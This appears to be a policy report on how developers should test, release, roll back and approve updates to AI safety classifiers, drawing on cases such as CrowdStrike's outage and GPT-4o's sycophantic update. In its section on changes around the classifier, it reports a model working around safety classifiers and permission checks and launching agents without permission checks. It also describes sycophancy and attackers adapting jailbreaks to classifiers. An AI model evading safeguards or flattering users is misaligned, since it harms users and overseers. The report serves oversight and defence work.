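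Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Their proposed updates averaged about 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old model, but all of them failed because each digit had only 35 to 37 test items. To release any update, a developer will probably have to accept wider margins for most groups and collect enough data for a narrow margin only where a miss could do the most damage.

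Covering several languages multiplies the number of groups to test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety classifier, warns that a classifier can do well in English but much worse in languages that its training barely covered. After every major round of training, HaloGuard's developers measured misses and false positives on a 17-language test set and compared the results with those for English. This is good practice, but the test set has only about 29,000 prompts and replies, or roughly 1,700 per language. Even if all 1,700 were harmful, they would be too few for 80% power at a 1-point margin with 6% of verdicts changing.

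A developer might also want results for each kind of harm in each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes joint testing of two models on five kinds of harm in ten languages, which makes 50 combinations. Testing each combination with 3,700 harmful prompts would require 185,000 prompts. In the joint testing, people also checked the verdicts of the language model that graded the answers. This check is useful because a grader that is unreliable in one language could hide a loss there.

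### Attackers who adapt

All the calculations above treat harmful requests as random draws from the same source as the test items. That is reasonable for someone who types a dangerous question without thinking about the classifier. But a determined attacker looks for requests the classifier misses, so if it is weak on questions about toxins in one language, the miss rate on those questions matters much more than the average.

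A fixed test set mostly contains attacks that the developer already knows about and has often trained the new version to block. The new version may therefore score better on the set while becoming easier to break with new attacks. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports results on disguised attacks separately from those on ordinary harmful requests. But a benchmark doesn't test whether attackers could get past a classifier by changing the attacks it blocks.

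To measure resistance to new attacks, the developer has to let people or automated tools attack both versions with the same time and budget. Replaying attacks found on the new version against the old one isn't enough, because the attackers will have shaped them to beat the new version, and many will fail on the old one even if the two are equally strong. The attackers should also not know which version they are facing, since they may try harder against the one they expect to be weak.

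Even this may not show whether the update weakened the classifier. Suppose red-teamers find 5 serious vulnerabilities in the old version and 10 in the new one after equal effort. If the two versions were equally hard to break, a split at least that unfavourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. The difference would therefore not be statistically significant, even though the new version might be twice as easy to break.

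## How are updates released and reversed, and what may an emergency skip?

No practical test will catch every weakness, so software teams release a change in steps and keep a way to undo it. Companies that run safety classifiers do the same. Releasing in steps is good at finding false positives before they affect many people, but much worse at finding misses.

### Recording and checking a new version

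A release starts with a fixed copy of everything that determines the classifier's verdicts, including the training data, code, weights and settings such as the threshold. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco installs each new version of its guardrails beside the old one, so an update can't disturb the version that customers already use. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at Uber, whose guardrail is a language model that compares messages with written lists of what a customer-facing AI agent may and may not do. Uber usually updates the lists rather than the weights, and the live system uses a snapshot that later edits don't change.

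Version records let a team detect mismatched parts, such as new weights running with the old threshold, and return to an earlier version. But an accurate record doesn't mean the classifier works well, and it covers only what the team thought to include. For example, a record of the classifier's own files would have left out the setting that stopped Anthropic's classifiers from running on its contractors' traffic.

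Next, the release system runs the new version on stored tests and stops the release if the version fails. Uber uses three sets: clear-cut cases that every version must get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. The new version must pass all three, and the examples that prompted the update can't be used to judge it. These tests will catch a corrupted file, a wrong threshold or a stored attack that the new version no longer detects, but they can't catch a new miss on an attack that isn't in the sets.

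The checks also have to cover both kinds of error, because an update that passes a check on misses alone may block more legitimate messages. When Pal and colleagues added a list of blocked requests to their list of allowed ones, the share of unwanted messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

Pass marks can be too loose as well. At Sangfor, Ming and colleagues release a retrained guardrail if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. Suppose a version has an F1 score of 99 on an earlier threat and no false positives, so it misses about 2% of harmful items. If the next version scores 94, still with no false positives, it misses about 11%, and the rule allows its release. Each version is compared only with the previous one, so such losses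 can add up. Stating the rule in miss rates would make the size of the loss much easier to see.

### Running the new version silently

In shadow mode, the new version scores live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions, so users notice no change. The developer can see how many harmless requests the new version would block, whether it is fast enough, and how it handles kinds of text missing from the test sets.

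In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of updates to embodied agents such as robots, isolated testing found 60% of the detected faults, and the other 40% appeared only in shadow mode. One type of fault, unstable retrying, never appeared in isolated tests because it depended on live timing. The 40% figure doesn't carry over to classifiers, but a classifier can also have timing faults that a stored test set won't reveal.

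Shadow mode can also reveal some misses, if someone reads the requests that the old version blocked and the new one would let through. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier misses 5 of those and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Suppose the new version misses 10 and flags only 0.5%, and for simplicity that it adds no new flags. The shadow run then lists about 5,000 requests to read, five of which are harmful.

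Reading 5,000 requests takes time, and a disagreement between two versions doesn't show which one is right. Pal and colleagues give unlabelled requests to a stronger model without telling it the guardrail's decision. A separate review then settles the cases where the guardrail and the stronger model disagree. It also covers a sample of the cases where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

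Even careful reading misses some problems. When both versions miss a harmful request, there is no disagreement to review. The old version still controls the conversation, so if it blocks an attacker's first message, nobody learns what the attacker would have got from the new version with a second or third. Attackers also can't adapt to the new version, because it never responds to their messages.

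### Giving the update to a few users first

After the shadow run, a staged release puts the new version in control of a small share of traffic. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for all its code and configuration changes. The change goes to a few machines or a small region, and an automatic system compares their error rates and other measurements with those of machines without it. If the results look bad, most of Meta's release systems restore the previous version without waiting for a person.

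This works well for faults that show up often. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new classifier that has doubled both of its error rates:

| Per day, in 10,000 requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful requests let through | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The developer would notice the extra flags on the first day. But the extra misses would come to only one harmful request every 20 days, so keeping the update at 1% for another week would hardly help to detect them. The developer has to measure misses before release, using the number of harmful test items worked out earlier.

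An automatic rollback rule that reverses any version flagging more requests than its predecessor will reject stricter classifiers and accept weaker ones. The rule should also stop a release when the number of flagged requests falls by more than the developer predicted.

Such alarms have to be reliable. KL and colleagues found that engineers soon ignored a check that often fired for no good reason, which was worse than having no check. Over a year, Meta cut the false positive rate of its checks from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data. Its engineers can also switch a check off for the smallest groups of machines, where there is too little data to judge. A check on a classifier's misses would have too little data at every stage.

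Staged release can help attackers, because while two versions of a classifier are live, someone with several accounts may be able to find out which one blocks less and use it.

### CrowdStrike's missing stages

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the two ways the company updated Falcon, its security software that runs on customers' computers, at the time. New versions of the software, including its AI models, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rules for spotting new attack behaviour did not go through these stages.

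At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released two of these rules, and Windows computers that received them began to crash. The company reversed the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had crashed 8.5 million machines, according to KL and colleagues. The reversal protected computers that had not yet received the update, but the others took much longer to recover. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by July 29.

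One of the rules used a 21st input, but Falcon supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that every earlier test had put a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the software had never tried to read the missing value. The program that checked new rules was also designed for 21 inputs. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked, and CrowdStrike says it released the new ones partly because it trusted those successes.

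CrowdStrike released the update "as part of regular operations" to collect data on possible new attack techniques, not in response to an emergency. It was routinely using a route designed for speed to release a whole class of changes.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike began testing every new rule individually and fixed the software so that a missing input would not crash it. It now releases new rules to a small group first and then to larger and larger groups, waiting at each stage to collect data. Customers have more control over when and where they receive new rules. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code and started an independent review of its release process.

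CrowdStrike's rules were hand-written patterns rather than a trained model, and the fault was a crash. A first stage with 1% of the affected machines would have crashed about 85,000, which CrowdStrike would surely have noticed before going further. A classifier that stops recognising one kind of attack could pass every stage without triggering an alarm. However, AI developers usually run classifiers on their own servers, so they can reverse a bad update without repairing customers' computers.

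### GPT-4o's good test results

OpenAI first tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group of users, and the results were encouraging. The update still made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

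The new model had done well on the stored tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no sycophancy test that could support their concern. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results, and later said this was "the wrong call". It also thinks that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, may have combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up.

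OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the measurements look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle updates.

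GPT-4o writes answers rather than screening them. Its flattery was visible in ordinary conversations, so OpenAI could identify the problem within days. A classifier's misses are much less likely to be noticed that quickly. The small trial is still a useful warning, because people would probably also prefer a weakened classifier that interrupts them less often. A trial that measures satisfaction could therefore favor releasing a less effective classifier.

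### When the old version is unsafe

Rollback is usually the cautious choice when a product has simply broken, but with a safety classifier it may restore a vulnerability that the update had fixed. It also can't recall dangerous answers that people have already received.

Suppose a developer retrains its classifier to block a new jailbreak, and the new version also blocks thousands of harmless requests. Restoring the old version would help those users but bring back the jailbreak, which may be public by then. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that researchers who submit cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 may publish them after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Publication makes a weakness more serious, and Anthropic's draft severity scale gives the highest discoverability score to jailbreaks that are already public.

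Older versions also become less effective even when no one publishes a specific flaw. Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They partly simulated the timing of the attacks from popularity votes on a jailbreak website, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain. Still, restoring a six-month-old version could remove protection against six months of new attacks.

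An old probe's weights or threshold may also no longer suit the guarded model if that model has changed since the probe was replaced.

A safer way to go back is to run both versions for a while and block any request that either one flags. In the earlier example, each version missed 50 of the 1,000 harmful items, but they had only 20 misses in common, so together they would miss 20. If each flags 1% of harmless requests, together they flag between 1% and 2%, and the developer pays to run two classifiers. Running both doesn't help if the new version's false positives are the reason for going back. The developer could then restore the old version with a narrow rule against the known jailbreak, or temporarily send requests on that subject to a less capable model.

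### Attackers and committees

Attackers move faster than review committees, so a slow review has its own cost in misses.

Retraining has become fast. Once a person has confirmed a threat, Ming and colleagues' system needs about five hours to generate examples, three to check them and six to train the new version. If the first round of training doesn't work well enough, another adds eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each threat. Cisco's release process for new models takes several days to weeks, mostly because Cisco wants to see how each model behaves before customers depend on it.

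A fast update doesn't have to increase false positives. On Sangfor's test set for gambling requests, the original guardrail flagged 17.8% of harmless items and the retrained one 1.5%. On role-play requests, the rate fell from 66.9% to 1.7%. These harmless items resemble the new threat, where the old guardrail did badly, so the figures don't measure the effect on ordinary traffic. Anthropic's emergency retraining in June 2026 blocked more harmless coding requests. Earlier that month, the company had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers against new threats. Its slower biology update reduced false positives, but that update was intended to block less.

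Most new attacks may not require such speed. In the last month of Piet and colleagues' data, detectors retrained weekly and monthly both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate, while one never retrained caught 94.5%. A week-long review would have reduced detection only slightly. But the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks of two machine-generated kinds absent from its training data. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. A developer therefore needs a faster route for sudden, unfamiliar attacks but shouldn't have to use it for every update.

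### What an emergency may skip

Many chemical plants include a quick route for emergencies in their management of change procedures. If a pump seal starts to leak at night, the shift supervisor might telephone the engineer on call, agree on a temporary clamp and write down the reason. The approval lasts for a short, stated period, and a full review within days decides whether to remove the clamp, replace it with a proper repair or accept it permanently. Details vary by company, but the people on duty still consider the hazard before they act. In the United States they have to, because the OSHA paragraph on management of change contains no exception for emergencies.

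Anthropic has promised part of this for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It says it will begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" in the most severe cases as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It also says it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic gives no time limit for the mitigations and doesn't say who would review them afterwards.

The best emergency measures are ones that can only add blocks. Cisco writes text-matching rules against new attacks for cover while it retrains its models. If the system blocks a request whenever either a rule or the classifier fires, adding a rule can't cause a new miss, and neither can lowering the threshold. An engineer and a second person could approve such a change within the hour, skipping the committee, the large test for lost detection and the long shadow run. They should still test the change on stored harmless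 requests, which takes minutes, and try it on a small share of traffic, because the CrowdStrike rules that caused the 2024 outage were also meant only to add detection.

Text-matching rules suit attacks that reuse a template, but they do little against an attack that people can reword freely. Lowering the threshold may not help either if the classifier gives the attack a very low score. The developer may then have to retrain the classifier, and rushed retraining can make it miss requests of any kind that it used to catch. To prevent this, the developer can run the new version alongside the old one and keep blocking any request that the old one flags. The developer can then release the new version the same day and complete the full tests before switching the old one off.

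Changes that make a classifier block less shouldn't use the emergency route, because a hasty exemption can open a hole that attackers find before reviewers do. This applies even when the blocking is itself an emergency, such as when a hospital's classifier suddenly blocks every question about medicines. Restoring the previous version is the better remedy if that version has no known weakness.

A person should confirm that a threat is real, however urgent it is. Ming and colleagues keep this step, although it takes time, because it makes their system harder to poison. Without it, an attacker could submit misleading examples and have the classifier learn from them within a day.

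A temporary measure also needs an end date that leaves time for retraining, which might take a few days at Sangfor's pace and several weeks at Cisco's. Before removing a rule, the developer should test the classifier on the original attack with the rule switched off, because the rule may have kept that attack out of the retraining data.

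## What approval and re-testing should each kind of classifier update trigger?

Most classifier updates aren't emergencies. A developer needs a routine procedure for these updates that is strict enough to catch a weakened classifier and light enough that people will follow it. The laws and company policies described earlier don't provide one.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) makes the closest published proposal. It would require a full re-evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals on fixed tests, and new documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour. Any change to a component such as a classifier would require disclosure within a set period, whatever the tests showed. Like OSHA's rule, this component rule applies before anyone knows whether the change is dangerous. But it requires only disclosure, and it treats a stricter classifier the same as a weaker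 one.

Before testing an update, developers already know whether it could let through something that the current version blocks, and whether they can list the requests it would affect. The scheme below bases the amount of review on these two facts. It is a proposal inferred from the evidence in the earlier sections, and no developer or regulator has adopted it.

| Change | Tests before release | Approver | Main records |
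|---|---|---|---|
| Identical files redeployed | Matching files, matching scores on stored requests, and a harmful test prompt on every route | The engineer in charge | File hashes, server and date |
| Threshold tightened | False positives by subject and type of customer | A second engineer | Old and new settings, predicted and actual flags |
| Threshold loosened | Review of the requests it would release; harmful test set at the new setting | Independent reviewer | Extra misses, distance from the baseline setting |
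| Retrained under the same policy | Non-inferiority tests against the last version and a fixed baseline; old jailbreaks; new attacks; shadow run | Independent reviewer, or an advance-approval plan | Data, weights, number of candidates, every negative flip |
| Changed policy or architecture | The retraining tests on a relabelled test set; expert review of newly allowed uses | The people who approved the model's release | Both policies, relabelled items, expert comments |
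| Changed guarded model, fallback or traffic route | Tests of the whole system; a harmful test prompt on every route | Release approvers for a new guarded model; independent reviewer for the rest | List of routes, with the classifier version on each |
| Temporary bypass | Substitute protection before it starts; working classifier after it ends | Independent reviewer | Owner, traffic covered, expiry time, proof of restoration |

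The independent reviewer works for the company but didn't build the update and isn't judged on the product's growth or on complaints about false positives. An update that combines several changes needs every test that applies to any of them, and the most senior approver that any of them requires. The reviewer should also decide which category the update belongs to, because a team in a hurry has a reason to pick an easier one. At the Louisville factory, managers skipped the hazard analysis for a new reactor by treating it as a copy of an old one.

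### Redeployed files and tighter thresholds

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. If the hashes of the weights and settings match the approved ones, the engineer has copied the right files. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed model by a hash, but none of the other 15 companies they examined offered an equivalent.

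Identical files can still produce different scores if the software around them differs. *Update Opacity* (2026), which covers high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, lists upgrades to operating systems and software libraries among the changes that may require reassessment, depending on their effects. For a classifier, rescoring a few thousand stored requests would reveal most such differences. The engineer should also send a harmful test prompt along every route to the model and confirm that the classifier blocks it, because the hashes can match even when traffic skips the classifiers, as Anthropic's contractor traffic did for eleven months.

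Tightening a threshold without changing the weights can only add flags, so the review can concentrate on the effect on harmless users. It should check groups separately, because a low average can hide a severe effect on one kind of work. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

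Heavy blocking can also harm safety indirectly. Customers whose work is blocked ask for exemptions, and staff who read too many false flags start to dismiss real ones. The second engineer should therefore check that whoever handles the flags can keep up with the predicted number.

A temporary tightening needs an end date. If nothing else has changed by then, the developer can return to the approved threshold without another review. Without an end date, the stricter setting becomes the approved one, and relaxing it later counts as loosening.

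### Looser thresholds and retraining

In the earlier example, raising the threshold released 8,004 stored requests, five of which were harmful. A reviewer should see those five and the answers the guarded model would have given. Comparing the new setting with both the current one and the baseline guards against small changes that add up. Anthropic has described adjusting its safety margin to be more confident of catching harm, but a company can also adjust such a margin to reduce complaints.

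Retraining could create a new miss anywhere, so it needs both the statistical tests and a search for new attacks. The reviewer should also read every negative flip on the test set. A 4,000-item set might produce 80 of them. The reviewer can read these in an afternoon and may notice, for example, that half use the same trick.

Some developers may want to retrain classifiers faster than anyone can review the updates. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates its classifiers every 24 hours. Testing each version in full would require 365 rounds of tests a year.

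It takes less work to run two versions permanently, instead of only in emergencies, with the last fully tested version beside the daily one. Once a month, the developer fully tests the latest daily version before it replaces the tested one. The developer can then keep updating the classifier daily without asking a reviewer to approve a new model every morning.

### New policies and architectures

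When the written policy changes, the old test labels no longer define success. Suppose a new policy allows 150 of 1,000 test items that the old policy treated as harmful:

| | Items | Old version flags | New version flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still harmful | 850 | 808 | 808 |
| Now allowed | 150 | 142 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 820 |

On the old labels, the catch rate falls from 95% to 82%, so the update appears to make the classifier much worse. On the items that still count as harmful, both versions catch 95.1%. The second comparison is the right one only if the company was right to allow those 150 items. Subject experts have to judge that, because it can't be determined by testing the classifier.

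A developer that relabels its test set after seeing the results could also easily hide a drop in performance by labelling the new misses harmless. The developer should therefore finish relabelling before anyone scores the new version.

A new architecture can change which text the classifier reads, and old attack results may then be weak evidence about the new design. Red-teamers should get an explanation of the design and time to look for weaknesses specific to it. The people who approved the model's release should approve changes to policy or architecture, because they relied on the old ones when they judged the model safe enough to release.

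### Changes around the classifier

A classifier that hasn't changed may still need re-testing when the model it protects changes. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to the new model's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which in Anthropic's tests gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

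If that also held for biology, the classifier would have more to catch. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and the guarded model would answer 10% of them. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of harmful requests get an answer. If a new model would answer 20%, that figure doubles to 1%, even though the classifier still misses 5%. Similarly, a change to a chemical plant can make an unchanged safety system act more often.

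A new model can also behave in ways that the old tests don't cover. Anthropic found rare cases where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, usually to complete a user's task. These cases, together with rarer ones where it launched other agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

Testing the whole system means sending in harmful requests and grading what the user receives, including the fallback model's answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also treats new features, such as web search, longer inputs or access to fine-tuning, as a reason to test again. Each could change what reaches the classifier.

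### Temporary bypasses

Every approved bypass should have an owner, a substitute protection and an expiry time, after which the software automatically switches the classifier back on. Logging should stay on throughout so that, if a bypass lasts longer than intended, the developer can score the stored traffic afterwards.

A register lists only the bypasses that somebody requested. To find the others, the developer can send harmful test prompts along every route each day. Daily tests might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic within a day, but only if someone had known to include the contractor platforms. The list of routes should come from records of every account and key that can reach the model, because the safety team's own list will omit any route the team has forgotten.

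An unregistered bypass should count as an incident even if nobody exploited it. The OSHA rule requires employers to start investigating within 48 hours when an event could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. The same deadline would suit AI developers.

### Records that keep a safety case current

If a developer used a safety case to justify releasing its model, each change record should name the parts of the case that the update affects. Otherwise, the case may still cite test results for a classifier that is no longer in use.

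Clymer and colleagues' example shows where such records would help most. One of its main claims is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is deployed. It supports this with the developer's promised procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But a developer can also remove them by accident, as Anthropic did when it disabled its classifiers for contractors. Daily test prompts and a complete change history would be better evidence for this claim than a promise.

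*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case state when it stops holding, in terms of model version, deployment context and capabilities. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose software that would update the case after each round of design or testing, and a separate tool that government bodies or accredited outsiders would use to check it. They also note that developers often judge an AI system by comparison with an existing one that nobody formally certified. Since being no worse than an untested version proves very little, the baseline for a classifier should be a version that the release approvers accepted after full testing.

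Outsiders need a shorter record. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback in Fable 5. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. A dated public log would show whether Anthropic had changed the classifier in between. Anthropic kept a similar log for Fable 5's *System Card* (2026). Two days after the launch, it noted, among spelling and chart corrections, that an earlier edition had described the first version of one safeguard.

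Such logs are uncommon. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine AI providers flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes, and none tied its content policy to a particular model version. Even the Fable 5.1 card's summary is unclear about whether "the same biological safeguards" means the classifier from June or the one Anthropic retrained in August.

### A sample advance-approval plan

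A developer that retrains every month could have its tests and pass marks approved once, in a plan with the same three parts as the FDA's. The sample plan below is for an invented classifier that screens for help with biological weapons. Its baseline version misses 5% of harmful test items.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Description of modifications** | Retrain the same architecture under the same policy, at most once a month. Keep the threshold within a band that flags 0.1% to 0.3% of a stored sample of harmless requests. |
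| **Modification protocol:** data | Keep 4,000 harmful items, 500 for each of eight kinds of harm, where the classifier team can't see them. Replace items before they become familiar. |
| Retraining | Record every candidate but submit only one to the sealed test. After a failure, use new items or a stricter test. |
| Pass marks, each with 95% confidence | Loss below 1 point against the last version, and below 3 points for each kind of harm. Total loss below 1.5 points against the fixed baseline. Miss rate below 7%. |
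| Attacks | Give attackers equal time on both versions. Reject the update if they find a serious method that works only on the new one. |
| Release | Run the new version silently, release it in stages, keep the old version ready and add a dated entry to the public log. |
| **Impact assessment** | Retraining may reopen an old jailbreak or weaken one kind of harm while the average holds. The tests by kind of harm and the stored jailbreaks address this. Several small losses may add up, which the fixed baseline addresses. |
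| **Grounds for leaving the plan** | A change to the policy, architecture, guarded model, fallback or routes; a threshold outside the band; two failed tests in a row; a jailbreak that works across several kinds of harm; an unregistered bypass; or twelve months since approval. |

The developer runs all the miss tests at the loosest threshold in the band, the one that flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Every other threshold in the band blocks at least as much, so once a version passes, staff can move its threshold within the band without retesting. The band is defined by flag rates rather than scores because a score of 0.5 may mean something different after retraining.

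The cap on total loss matters when each update looks acceptable by itself. The table shows how large a loss the tests leave open, in percentage points, for three updates in a row:

| Update | Against the last version (must be below 1) | Against the baseline (must be below 1.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.75 | Released |
| Second | 0.89 | 1.24 | Released |
| Third | 0.89 | 1.66 | Blocked |

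The third update does as well against its predecessor as the second did. But it misses 150 items that the baseline caught and catches only 110 that the baseline missed. The measured loss is 40 items in 4,000, or 1 percentage point, and the upper confidence limit is 1.66 points. Only the plan's approvers can replace the baseline, and only with a version that has proved better than it.

The miss rate has a separate limit because a new version could match the baseline and still be unfit for use. For example, the baseline may start to miss 15% of the test set as the developer adds attackers' new methods to it.

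A good update will sometimes fail under this plan. If 4% of verdicts change at random, a version as good as the current one would pass all eight harm-category tests only about 70% of the time. That is tolerable for a classifier that guards against biological weapons, and the old version keeps running in the meantime. A developer could choose wider margins for a spam classifier.

If a ground for leaving the plan applies, updates go through ordinary review until the approvers accept a new plan. The current version stays in service unless it is the problem, in which case the emergency measures apply. UK AISI also lists outside developments, such as newly discovered ways around safeguards, as a reason to test, so a developer may have to leave the plan even if it has changed nothing.

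### The August 2026 biology update as a test

Under this scheme, Anthropic's August 7 biology update counts as a policy change, because the company rewrote the classifier's constitution before retraining the classifier. The sample plan could not have covered this update. By August 7, Anthropic had also changed the biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If it made that change separately, the change needed its own file.

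The file for the biology update should contain ten items. Anthropic's announcement covers them as follows:

| Item in the file | What the announcement contains |
|---|---|
| Reason for the change | A full explanation |
| Old and new policies | A general description |
| Expert comments | A statement that internal and external experts gave feedback |
| Effect on harmless requests | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks, without the rates before and after |
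| Misses on uses that should still trigger a block | An assurance that the classifier will "generally trigger" |
| Negative flips | Nothing |
| Attacks on the new version | No results |
| Fallback model's biology skills | A statement that Opus 5 is less capable, without test results |
| Approver | Nothing |
| Conditions for reversing the update | Nothing |

One item is complete, five are partial and four are missing. These counts cover only what Anthropic disclosed, and it may have had all ten items on file. Publishing some of them, such as a list of harmful requests that the new classifier misses, would be unwise. But disclosing the approver's role or the number of test items would hardly help an attacker.

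Under the scheme, Anthropic would have relabelled its harmful test set under the new constitution, then compared the two classifier versions on all the requests that should still be blocked. It would also have checked a random sample of the newly allowed requests. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and found none harmful, they could be fairly confident that no more than about 1 in 1,000 of the newly allowed requests were harmful. This would probably have added days to an update that had already taken several weeks, but the delay would not have left a known vulnerability unfixed, because the update was meant to reduce false positives.

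### Where the medical comparison breaks down

People change their prompts to get past a classifier, so a miss rate measured in March may be wrong by June even if the developer changes nothing. One answer is to set a limit on how easy the system is to attack, as well as on how many test items it misses. In Clymer and colleagues' example, paid attackers keep testing the safeguards throughout deployment, and the developer estimates the risk from how long they take to get past them. If that estimate is on course to exceed a set limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

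In Clymer and colleagues' illustrative simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after a jailbreak defeats the safeguards, so the developer could take up to two months to notice and still have a month to respond. Those figures depend on very uncertain estimates. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach also works badly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. In such cases, a developer needs wider safety margins because a monthly procedure is too slow.

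No regulator authorises classifiers, so an AI company can rewrite its own plan, whereas a manufacturer that breaks an FDA-authorised plan may be selling an illegal device. Companies have already rewritten commitments in their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026) records a change from a promise that a safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming to a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also records that xAI replaced its commitment to external red-team testing of safeguards without explaining why. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the assessors wanted more detail on what would make an update to a safety case necessary.

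The best reply is that chemical plants also approve their own changes. OSHA doesn't approve each new valve, but employers must certify at least every three years that they have checked their compliance, and must document that they have corrected any deficiencies. An AI company could come closer to this level of accountability by putting its plan in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, because it can be penalized for breaking that framework. The reply is only partly convincing, because the company can still weaken the framework. Publicly explaining each change to the framework would at least make it harder to weaken quietly.

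Harmful cases are also much rarer for a classifier. Hospitals see real emergencies all the time, so a device manufacturer can test on recordings of them and count misses after release. An AI developer has to write most of its test requests for help with biological weapons itself, and it relies on experts to judge whether real attackers would ask the same things. The plan's 7% limit on the miss rate therefore applies only to the test set, and the rate among real attackers could be quite different. The plan's comparisons with earlier versions are more reliable, because both versions are tested on the same artificial items and a large drop in detection would usually still show.

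Finally, a published plan may help attackers. If they read that the classifier may miss up to 7% of harmful items, they might calculate that ten independent attempts have up to a 52% chance of at least one success. They could learn much the same by trying, but the developer shouldn't tell them which subjects the classifier handles worst.

The remedy is for developers to publish less than they show auditors. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends sharing the full justification for safeguards with relevant third parties and possibly publishing a redacted version. Chemical companies have a similar problem with trade secrets. The OSHA rule requires these companies to give people who do hazard analyses and compliance audits all the information they need, but allows the companies to require confidentiality agreements. An AI developer could publish the types of change, the approvers'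 roles and the number of tests, and keep exact thresholds and known weaknesses confidential.

### Who should approve?

The classifier team understands an update best and can approve it fastest. These are strong reasons to let the team approve updates when a jailbreak is spreading, so the scheme lets two engineers tighten a threshold. But the team has a conflict of interest over any update that could weaken the classifier, because it wants its work released and hears far more from blocked users than about missed attacks.

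The same conflict arises if an AI system prepares the update. Sangfor's process already needed only about two hours of human work per threat. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes designs that place authorisation outside the system that acts. Developers should apply this principle to retraining, so that a model that writes the training data and runs the tests does not also approve the result.

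An independent internal group can read the sensitive material and still answer within a day. Stan reports that the companies in the White House accord have agreed to form internal safety teams by December 31, so those teams could soon take on this job. But the group's managers also want the product to succeed, so the group should put its decisions in writing, and the board should find out if an executive overrules it.

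An outside auditor is harder to pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that users, investors and governments need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist, and that auditors need deep access to non-public information to make this possible. But auditors who approved each update would later be auditing their own decisions, and they would struggle to keep up with a company that retrains weekly. They can do more good by examining the advance-approval plan before it takes effect, then repeating the tests on randomly chosen past updates.

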